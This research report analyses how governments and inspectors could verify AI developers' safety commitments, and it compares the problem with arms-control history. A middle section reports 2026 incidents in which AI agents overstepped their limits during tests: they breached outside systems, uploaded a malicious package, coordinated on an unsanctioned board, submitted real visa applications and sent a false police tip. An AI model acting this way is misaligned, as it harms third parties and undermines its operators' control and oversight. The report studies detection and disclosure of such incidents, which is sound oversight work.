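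Several researchers have considered whether the pattern of power use could show what kind of work the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, suggests that it may help distinguish developing a model from serving customers, but considers it too coarse to enforce a rule against a specific kind of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) expects such methods to struggle against a government that is trying to deceive inspectors. It considers them more promising if inspectors get temporary access to the developer's code, because they could then learn what pattern of power use each kind of job produces.

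### Customs and financial records

Chips can be easier to follow than buildings, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. A developer can also spread one training run over many sites, none of which looks remarkable. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips, although it was not meant to include small sites. An analyst with these records would know roughly how many chips a developer has, but often not where they are, let alone what they are being used for.

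Customs data could reveal a surge of chip imports into a region that has declared no use for them, but a government could evade this check by making its own chips or using old ones. Banks could flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, but a government could evade this by buying through shell companies.

Financial records can also provide evidence about safety promises. If a developer says that an outside firm tested its new model for cyber misuse, but its accounts show no payment to any such firm, the missing payment would be worth asking about, though the firm might have worked for free. A payment would show even less, since a company can pay for a bad test. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger methods because companies can forge documents, although forgery is harder when employees can safely report it.

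### Intercepted communications

Signals intelligence could capture direct evidence of a broken commitment, such as an email in which a manager tells staff to skip a test. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that governments use it to watch organisations with the relevant skills and to look for projects they don't know about. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects, out of the 28 mechanisms he lists. This is an informal judgement, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. For companies that operate openly and accept monitoring, he prefers automated checks of their code and of how they use their models.

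Interception would miss an agreement to skip a test if people made it in an unrecorded conversation. Messages are also easy to misread. For example, "we can drop the cyber run" might refer to a duplicate run. Finding no messages about a test doesn't show that the test never happened, since an agency rarely collects everything a company writes.

There is little public evidence about how well interception would work. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate where it would fail. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of intelligence activities "unclear" and add that third parties would find the results hard to verify. An agency may lose its source if it reveals an intercepted email, but if it says only that it has secret evidence, others have to trust it without seeing that evidence.

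### Whistleblowers and other human sources

Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and interviews with 18 experts to propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three of them depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which includes electronic spying. All three rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as data-centre staff.

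Insiders are less promising for some commitments than these numbers imply. Hundreds of engineers might know that a large training run was continuing, but perhaps only a manager and a few testers would know that a particular test was never run. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a violator could confine the secret to a small, carefully vetted group. They also expect fewer people to be involved as AI systems take over more of the work.

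Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblower programmes let employees confidentially read some of the claims their employer has made to the verifier, because employees can't report a false claim they haven't seen. They also suggest regular in-person meetings, so that the employer can't easily cut off contact, and rewards for accurate reports.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Wasil and colleagues cite a case against Merrill Lynch that ended in a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards to three whistleblowers. This model would be hard to apply to voluntary safety commitments, because there is usually no penalty to fund the reward.

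In interviews, employees may reveal a violation without meaning to. An interviewer could separately ask five people who ran the cyber test, when they ran it and what surprised them. If the test never happened, they would all have to invent the same detailed story. To protect trade secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions.

Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in less than a year and could show whether developers follow "loosely defined safety commitments". Most technical methods can check only precise claims, such as how many chips a company used, but a tester can explain what "thorough testing" meant in practice and whether anyone took it seriously.

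Insiders can also be wrong. A tester who left in March may not know that a colleague finished the testing in April, and someone with a grievance may exaggerate. Verifiers still need documents or a second person to confirm what an insider tells them.

A whistleblower chooses to report something, often to a civilian office, whereas an intelligence officer recruits a source in secret. Whistleblowers and recruited sources may provide the same information, but whistleblowing does much less damage to trust between the government and the company.

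### Inspection

Inspectors at a developer's offices could interview staff, read test records and review code. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors also check whether the company properly carries out its evaluations and safeguards. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists compliance with safety testing among the things verifiers could check now or soon, and human-led audits as one way to check it.

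This is the most direct way to find out whether a test took place, but the developer might alter its logs, hide some of its code or move the work to another company that inspectors don't visit. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a deeper problem: arms inspectors can rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, such as the neutrons coming from a missile, but there is no equivalent for the harm an AI system might do. It is therefore easier for an inspector to confirm that a test happened than to confirm that it was a good test.

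Scher compares two ways of organising inspections. Full-time auditors could work inside the company, as federal inspectors have done at every American nuclear plant since 1978. Or the company could keep records and hand some over on request. It would accept this more readily, but the evidence would be weaker. Devices in or attached to chips might eventually reduce how much inspectors need to see, but most aren't ready.

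### What is lawful at home and abroad

The American government can lawfully use several of these methods at home. It can buy commercial satellite images. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed environmental officials to photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant, though it suggested that using equipment the public can't normally get, such as satellite technology, might require one. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it ruled that police needed a warrant to point a thermal imager at a house, but it has not settled how that rule applies to a data centre. Customs officers already collect import records, banks report suspicious transactions, and any agency may listen to a whistleblower. Electricity records usually require the utility's cooperation or a legal demand.

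FISA and Executive Order 12333 largely keep US intelligence agencies from using interception or secret recruitment on an ordinary developer in the United States. American law allows much more use of these methods abroad, although the country concerned will usually regard them as crimes.

Routine inspections and interviews generally need the developer's consent and, abroad, the host government's as well.

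### The six commitments against the methods

None of these researchers rated their methods against the six commitments that matter most here, so the table's ratings are inferences from their work. The ratings describe how much the evidence would show if someone obtained it, not how likely anyone is to obtain it.

| Commitment | Satellite images and electricity use | Customs and financial records | Intercepted communications | Whistleblowers and interviews | Inspection |
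|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training | Weak: chips are running, but the work is unclear | Weak: may show new chip purchases or rentals | Strong if staff discuss the run | Strong: many engineers would know | Strong: job logs and saved copies of the model |
| Test before release | None | Weak: may show payments to outside testers | Strong if someone orders staff to skip a test | Strong, but few people may know | Strong: dated test records, if genuine |
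| Restrict dangerous capabilities | None | Weak: may show payments from an unapproved customer | Moderate: staff may discuss exceptions | Moderate: sales or safety staff may know of exceptions | Strong: access records |
| Secure weights | None | None | Moderate: may reveal a theft, which is not proof of a breach | Strong: staff know which rules people ignore | Strong: inspectors can try the controls |
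| Report incidents | None | Weak: may show payments to victims | Moderate: victims or staff may discuss the incident | Strong: staff may know what the company left out | Moderate: the company may have kept no record |
| Appoint auditors and board committees | None | Moderate: shows whether the company pays an auditor | Seldom needed | Moderate: staff may know what the auditor was allowed to see | Strong: contracts and minutes |

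Satellite images and electricity use help verify only one of the six commitments, and only slightly. They can indicate how large a data centre is, but they almost never show whether a developer skipped a safety test. Whistleblowers, interviews and inspections provide the best evidence overall, and none of these requires an intelligence agency. Interception is the only method in the table that is specialised intelligence work and could provide strong evidence of a skipped test. It is also the method that American law most clearly bars agencies from using on American developers.

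### A developer says it has paused training

Suppose an American developer announces that it stopped all frontier training on 1 March. A verifier would first have to ask what the company means by "frontier training". The company might have stopped building models from scratch but kept improving an existing one, which can also make it much more capable.

The company has a 100-megawatt data centre with about 100,000 chips. Satellite images from April show that its cooling towers are still working, which proves little. The site's electricity use has fallen by 10%. This could mean that training has stopped and customers are using most of the freed chips, or that the company has moved part of its training elsewhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can rent capacity in other countries, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might be able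 to do a large training run together.

Financial records might reveal a new contract to rent chips. The verifier could then ask the company what the chips are for, but the contract alone wouldn't prove a violation.

The people who run the training jobs would know. If one of them reports that a run continued until 20 March, the verifier has a specific claim to check. She can interview other engineers and ask to see the software that assigns jobs to chips and the copies of the model saved during training. A copy from 15 March with newly changed weights would be very hard to explain.

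With the company's consent, she could also compare its records with the site's capacity. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If the records show 60 million for customers and 4.8 million for idle time and repairs, 7.2 million are missing, as many as 10,000 chips provide in a month. Baker and colleagues propose a more rigorous version of this check that would use sensors on the chips, making the records harder to fake.

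A promise to pause research as well would be much harder to verify. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or the equivalent, to create around half of the algorithmic improvements used in two well-known models. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Some improvements can only be confirmed at a larger scale, where testing is easier to detect, but a company could do a lot of useful work before that.

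The verifier might get another clue months later, if the company releases a model far better than its earlier ones. Scher proposes looking for such unexplained gains but says they justify only further investigation, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model should be from what went into it.

### How much an alarm is worth

Even a good detection method can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

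If 2% of developers who announced a pause were secretly breaking it, 20 of every 1,000 such announcements would be false. Suppose an agency had a method that raised an alarm in 90% of real breaches, but also in 5% of cases where the developer was keeping its promise. It would raise alarms for 18 of the 20 false announcements and 49 of the 980 true ones. The chance that any one of these 67 alarms was correct would be about 27%.

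A 27% chance of a breach is enough reason to ask a company questions, but not enough to accuse it in public. Catching every breach would raise the figure only to 29%, while reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 65%. Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. If the agency ran it every month and each result were independent, an honest developer would have a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year.

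A second source can help a lot. Suppose another method, equally accurate and entirely independent of the first, examines the 67 cases that set off the first alarm. It would flag about 16 of the 18 real breaches and two or three of the 49 false alarms. When both methods raise an alarm, the chance of a breach is about 87%.

Combining two methods only works if they make their mistakes for different reasons. Suppose one analyst studies the data centre's heat and another its electricity use, and both conclude that the company is still training. If the real cause is a surge in customers, both will be wrong. If the second method raises an alarm whenever the first one does, it adds nothing and the chance of a breach stays at 27%. If it repeats half of the first method's false alarms and still catches 90% of the real breaches, the chance rises to only about 40%.

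Human sources can overlap in the same way. Two employees may be repeating one rumour, or an intercepted message may quote a news story that came from the original whistleblower. Analysts therefore need to know where each source got its information, which is difficult when an agency hides its sources' identities from its own staff. An engineer's account and a saved copy of the model corroborate each other better, because the file's existence doesn't depend on the engineer having understood events correctly.

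No public study measures how often any of these methods would catch a broken safety promise or wrongly suggest one. The 90% in the example is probably too high for most of them.

### Domestic and foreign developers

The case for using intelligence agencies is much weaker for domestic developers than for foreign ones. A government can pass laws that require its own companies to open their records, and it can also protect employees who speak out and punish false statements. California's SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers, and a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been before Congress since May 2025. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in a 2026 report that domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, because the government can threaten legal action. For American companies, the institute recommends more disclosure, better protection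 for whistleblowers and a larger civilian testing centre that can place staff inside the developers.

The United States has none of these options with a developer in China, whose government can refuse inspections and stop employees from talking to foreigners. Intelligence may be the only source of information. Anyone can test a model whose weights the developer has published, as many Chinese developers do, but testing the model doesn't show what tests the company ran before release or what it keeps for its own use.

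IFP therefore wants the NSA, CIA and FBI to devote more effort to Chinese AI. Their targets would include regulators, AI companies' executives and computer systems, leading researchers, and chip makers. A joint team would combine human sources with intercepted communications, and analysts across several agencies would have access to the raw intelligence. One aim is to warn senior officials when Chinese development poses an imminent risk or when companies flout "various risk management commitments". IFP also recommends hiring private AI specialists to help interpret the intelligence, since analysts who have never trained a model may not recognise when a developer has skipped a test.

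IFP also recommends that the agencies use satellite images, infrared sensors, human sources, intercepts and supply-chain records to find out where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips and how they use them. It expects this to matter most if countries make a deal before better verification technology is ready. Locating the chips looks more achievable than finding out how they are used, for the same reasons as in domestic monitoring.

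IFP doesn't estimate how often this collection would succeed. Sharing raw intelligence more widely would give more people the chance to leak it, and the results would be difficult to use in public. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to catch Chinese violations and on China to catch American ones, since each has an interest in doing so. This makes it more likely that someone would report a real violation, but it also gives each country a motive to exaggerate a doubtful one.

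A treaty could make this kind of collection more reliable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which American and Chinese intelligence would supplement an international technical body. It borrows a clause from Cold War arms control that forbids each side from interfering with the other's satellites and sensors. Without such a clause, a Chinese company could hide a data centre from American satellites without breaking any promise.

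## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about detection and disclosure

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems or submitted false information to real websites, mostly during testing. Each incident is a test of whether anyone outside the company would have found out if the developer had not disclosed it, which matters most for the promise to report incidents. An incident doesn't prove that the developer broke a safety commitment.

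### Who found out first

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI made this public the next day. The agents had left plenty of evidence. METR later counted more than 70,000 messages and files that they had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board.

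OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three breaches the next day, notified the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest breach dated from April. By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

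That search missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, which was investigating the breaches, and that the transcripts showed a fourth break-in, from January. A wider scan covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and Anthropic said it had found no other case as serious.

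Anthropic then looked for milder cases. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form. It sent the US State Department one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed a day later and did not name the agencies involved.

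The same review found that on 18 July a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Police said Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told them on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). A spam filter had stopped the tip before any investigator saw it.

Two other cases are much less well documented. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days later. Google's Gemini models intruded on outside systems during tests in May, and Google confirmed this in September after a press report.

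The table leaves a cell blank where the public record doesn't give an answer.

| Incident | Date of event | First detector | Victim or government told | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: fourth breach to come to light | January | Anthropic, in or after August | | 9 September |
| Anthropic: first three breaches to come to light | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
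| Google: Gemini test intrusions | May | | | September, after a press report |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May (one) and August (19) | Anthropic, late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | | 10 September | |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

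Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have found the problem itself, and its case became public fastest. Anthropic found all four of its incidents in the table by reading its own records. Journalists and outside researchers also contributed to detection and disclosure. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* said that companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

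None of these accounts describes an intelligence agency detecting an incident or tracing one to a developer. The closest documented case involves a civilian state body, Britain's AI Security Institute, which knew of the incident because it was running the test in which it occurred. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during that testing.

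### Could intelligence agencies have shortened the delays?

An agency would have had to notice unusual activity and then connect it to an AI developer. Ordinary security tools sometimes caught the activity. In one of the breaches, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. The Philadelphia spam filter also worked. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either tool led anyone to Anthropic.

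An intelligence agency that sees attacks on many networks might have done better at making the connection. One Anthropic model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application, and somebody watching enough of those targets could have traced the scan to its source. But Anthropic says its models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, so the activity would have looked much like everyday criminal hacking. The trail would also have led to test machines in a contractor's environment, and the agency would have needed the contractor or Anthropic to explain what the machines were for. Neither the contractor nor Anthropic knew that the machines could reach the internet.

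The best evidence was in the transcripts. In all four runs that attacked one company, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, so anyone who read them at the time would have learned of the breach months earlier. Legal limits on collecting information about American companies would have made it very hard for US agencies to obtain the transcripts secretly. The agencies could have read them with Anthropic's consent, but a civilian inspector could have done the same.

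Spot checks would probably have missed these breaches. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved a breach, so an inspector who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. When Anthropic searched the whole set, it found all three incidents in a day. Checking the test setup might have been easier still, since The Next Web reports that all four incidents happened in tests built by the same contractor. An inspector who had tried to reach the internet from those machines in January might have prevented the later incidents.

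The case for involving intelligence agencies is stronger when the victim is a government. The Australian Signals Directorate intercepts foreign communications but also advises Australian government bodies on cyber security, so it could have had a lawful reason to examine odd activity on the Medicare portal. Whether it did so is not public. The visa applications left less evidence for network defenders, because they came through a public form and no one hacked the department's systems. A clerk who questioned the 19 incomplete applications would have been more likely than the NSA to detect the problem.

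The claim that intelligence agencies would have shortened these delays has little support. It is plausible for the Medicare portal, but in the Hugging Face case an agency could have saved a few days at most, by working out before 20 July whose agents were responsible. For the other incidents, the claim mostly depends on giving the agency records that would have been just as useful to someone else. For example, a request from METR, a nonprofit, during its investigation led Anthropic to the breach its own review had missed.

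### Would a duty to report have done as much?

A company's duty to report an incident normally begins when the company learns of it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) therefore distinguishes between when an incident happens, when it is detected and when notice is given. In the Anthropic cases, most of the delay came before detection.

Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and another nine to tell the police. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the total from 81 days to 75. The same rule would have saved almost no time for the breaches that Anthropic found on 24 July, because the company told the victims three days later anyway. By then, the earliest victim had gone at least 88 days without knowing. Under the rule, the State Department might have heard about the visa applications about a week sooner,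 but the most recent one was already about a month old when Anthropic found it.

The duty would have helped more if a company knew about an incident and kept quiet. That may have happened with the Medicare portal or the Gemini intrusions, but the record doesn't show when OpenAI or Google found out. A 72-hour rule would have removed nearly all of the 84 days if OpenAI learned of the Medicare access in June, but almost none if it learned in September.

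In the cases where all the dates are known, a duty to search for incidents would have helped far more than a duty to report them. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. Even a weekly scan of transcripts would probably have cut a three-month delay to about a week. Without a duty to search, a reporting duty could discourage companies from looking for incidents, because they only have to report what they find.

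Disclosure also depends on how the law defines an incident. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, but defines them mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Twenty unprocessed visa applications would almost certainly not count. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would require developers to report "major" safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. The draft is early and private, and it would override some state laws on incident reporting.

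A duty to report, without a duty to monitor, would have done less than early detection. It would have been about as limited as an intelligence agency without access to the transcripts, though cheaper and much less intrusive. A duty to both monitor and report would have shortened more of the known delays than either.

### The incidents that are missing

This evidence covers only incidents that somebody found and made public. An intelligence agency might have been most useful for the ones nobody found. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an AI systems expert interviewed by Reuters suspects leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed.

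The sample also overrepresents companies that search for incidents. Anthropic accounts for four of the seven rows in the table, but it scanned hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found, including things as minor as a misdirected form. Its share of the table is therefore weak evidence about whether its models misbehave more than other companies' models. For the same reason, most of the precise dates come from a company's account of its own conduct, with some confirmation from the State Department and the Philadelphia police.

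Classified work is also missing from the public accounts. An agency might have noticed one of these attacks and warned the victim privately, or recognised a developer's test machines and said nothing to protect a source, and the public accounts would look the same as if it had done neither. The lack of any documented agency role in detecting these incidents therefore doesn't prove that agencies had none.

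These incidents also did not test the other commitments directly. An unauthorised visa application leaves a trace outside the company, but a skipped safety test or poorly guarded weights may not. If outsiders mostly failed to notice models acting on the open internet, they would presumably be even less likely to notice failures inside the company.

### Clayton's proposal for mandatory reporting

The government responded quickly to the visa applications. In its "not optional" statement of 9 October, Clayton's task force also said it had told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public. Curi and colleagues reported that officials described the statement as a mandate, but it carried no penalty for non-compliance.

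According to MeriTalk, Clayton cited the visa applications in his 17 October interview as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. He also denied that a model's autonomy excuses its developer: "If your product does that, you are responsible." His statement addresses who should pay and repair, but leaves open how the government would learn of an incident that the developer had not found.

The measures that followed are mostly voluntary. The White House said the reporting system that Emil Michael is designing would give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Trump's AI task force also planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, with members from the Justice Department and the FTC.

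On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. It does not count if the main cause was an outsider tricking the model. The visa applications look like a control incident, as Hoefer observes, although nobody hacked anything.

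The practices call for developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. These steps would help with detection as well as reporting. The practices also set up channels for companies to tell the three agencies about incidents and near-misses. The NSA therefore has a documented role in receiving these reports, but reporting is voluntary.

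Hoefer points out that an engineer's candid account of what failed, and when the company knew, is useful both to people trying to prevent the next incident and to anyone suing or prosecuting the company. Companies may write less in their reports if they expect the FTC to read every one. But if the government promises never to use the reports for enforcement, it gives up some of the evidence it would need to punish concealment.

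On 12 November, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA. Members also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. On 3 December, officials and the accord's signatories agreed on deadlines, none of which concerns incident reporting.

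## Earlier cases of agencies checking weapons limits and commercial technology

Intelligence agencies have checked other kinds of promises for decades by counting missiles, passing tips to nuclear inspectors and examining telecoms equipment for security flaws. These cases give some idea of how agencies might check AI developers, but the comparison is imperfect. Weapons treaties bind states and cover physical objects, whereas AI developers are private companies that can change their products every week.

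### Counting missiles from space

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on nuclear weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against incoming missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. Both relied on "national technical means", a euphemism for spy satellites and other intelligence collection that each state ran itself, and neither provided for on-site inspectors.

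Article XII of the treaty requires each side to use these means in line with international law and not to interfere with the other side's. It also forbids deliberate concealment that impedes verification, though neither side has to change its normal construction practices. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev say the treaty set the precedent for openly accepting such collection. They consider compliance verified only when a state can reliably detect noncompliance.

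By 1972 American satellites could check weapons limits on large, fixed objects. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified files, describes how CORONA satellites photographed huge areas at low resolution to find sites, and GAMBIT satellites then took detailed pictures of a few of them. In 1968 analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year.

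The negotiators mostly limited what satellites could count. The Interim Agreement froze fixed land-based launchers, of which the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618. According to the introduction to the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* (2021), the United States wanted to ban mobile missiles because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused and the agreement did not cover them. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that the agreement did not limit warheads either, so both countries could fit several to each missile.

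American spy satellites complicated a ban on testing missiles with several warheads because they dropped their film back to earth in capsules, often several per satellite. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites, could find no observable feature that reliably distinguished a satellite releasing capsules from a missile releasing warheads.

An AI agreement that relied on satellites would probably have the same bias, limiting data centres and saying little about safety tests.

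NRO officers worried that negotiators expected too much. One wrote that he was trying to moderate the "patent optimism regarding verification" in other officials' drafts. The office estimated that, in the worst case, monitoring would require two more satellites a year of each main type, at an extra cost of $96 million for one type and $48 million for the other. Small eavesdropping satellites would add $8–28 million. The extra cost was probably lower, because the United States would have watched Soviet missiles with or without a treaty. Verifying American developers' AI commitments would not save money in this way, because no agency already collects their test records.

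The government wanted to keep the satellites' existence secret, but Congress and the public needed to know about them to believe that anyone could verify the treaties. In May 1969 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, proposed an open satellite system solely to check compliance. It would have given the United States evidence it could show in public if it accused the Soviet Union of a violation. The government did not adopt the idea.

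### Settling doubts in private

The treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met to discuss suspicious findings. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department account of these discussions.

In 1973 the United States spotted silos of a new design at Soviet missile sites. They would have broken the Interim Agreement if they were built to hold missiles. Soviet officials said the silos were control centres for launching missiles from other silos. Later intelligence supported this explanation, and the United States dropped the matter in early 1977.

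Other doubts ended less clearly. In 1973 and 1974, American observers came to believe that a Soviet air-defence radar was tracking ballistic missiles during tests. The tracking could have been ordinary test measurement or an early step towards a banned missile defence. It stopped shortly after the United States raised it, and the State Department's account does not establish which explanation was right. The United States also complained in 1974 that the Soviet Union was hiding more of its weapons work, and by early 1975 the concealment had stopped increasing.

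Neither side could publish the commission's proceedings without the other's consent. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told senators that privacy had made the exchanges more candid, though he acknowledged that it conflicted with the American preference for openness. A similar forum could help a government and a developer clear up misunderstandings. But developers make many of their safety commitments to the public, which would learn nothing from a private settlement.

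The treaty's best-known violation took much longer to resolve. In July 1983 an American satellite detected a ten-storey radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, several years after construction had begun, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, but this one was far inland. Soviet officials claimed that it tracked objects in space, a use the two countries had agreed to allow.

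Satellites could show where the radar was and which way it faced, but the Soviet government could still dispute its purpose. The Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded in an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze did not admit this publicly until October 1989, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported.

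A data centre's purpose is even harder to judge from above than a radar's, because no visible feature indicates it as clearly as a radar's position and direction do.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Satellites were much less useful for checking limits on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned these weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it while secretly expanding its weapons work, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and satellite images of a laboratory's roof don't show which it is being used for.

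In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected an accident at a weapons plant, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In the 1980s Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, considered the Soviet explanation plausible. He later led a team that visited the city and showed in 1994 that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

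Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, followed him to the West in 1992. They described a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and had prepared plague and smallpox for use in war. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged in 1992 that the work had continued after the ban.

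British intelligence protected and questioned Pasechnik, and his information helped Western agencies understand sites they had been photographing for years. But by then the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for more than 14 years. The United States and Britain at first raised the matter privately, partly to avoid weakening the reformist Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, so the public learned of it late. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and outsiders could not confirm that all the work had ended.

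A skipped safety test is more like the Soviet biological weapons programme than a missile silo, because the people involved know about it and hardly anyone else can see it. But Pasechnik had to flee his country to tell anyone about the programme, while an engineer in San Francisco can call a regulator or a journalist. An intelligence agency can therefore add much less than it did in Pasechnik's case.

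### Satellite photographs of North Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its statute invites member states to give it useful information, which can include intelligence.

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, which can be used in nuclear bombs, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from its facilities at Yongbyon. Laboratory analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so its declaration was probably false.

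The United States then gave the IAEA satellite photographs that appeared to show North Korea hiding a nuclear waste store at Yongbyon. The waste's composition could reveal how much plutonium the country had made. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's head, showed the photographs to its governing board in a closed meeting, and the board asked for access to two suspected sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to accept inspections.

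American intelligence had told the IAEA's inspectors where to look in North Korea. The photographs were persuasive because the inspectors had already found a discrepancy by testing their own samples, so the agency's board did not have to rely on the United States alone. But no photograph could show how much plutonium North Korea had, and the inspectors never got the access they wanted. Using American intelligence also let North Korea accuse the IAEA of working for its enemy.

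An intelligence agency that learned of an undeclared AI training site abroad could similarly tell a civilian inspectorate, which would then gather its own evidence. But if the host government refused access, the inspectorate might only be able to report the refusal, just as the IAEA could only report North Korea to the UN Security Council.

### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments supplied it with experts and intelligence, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it.

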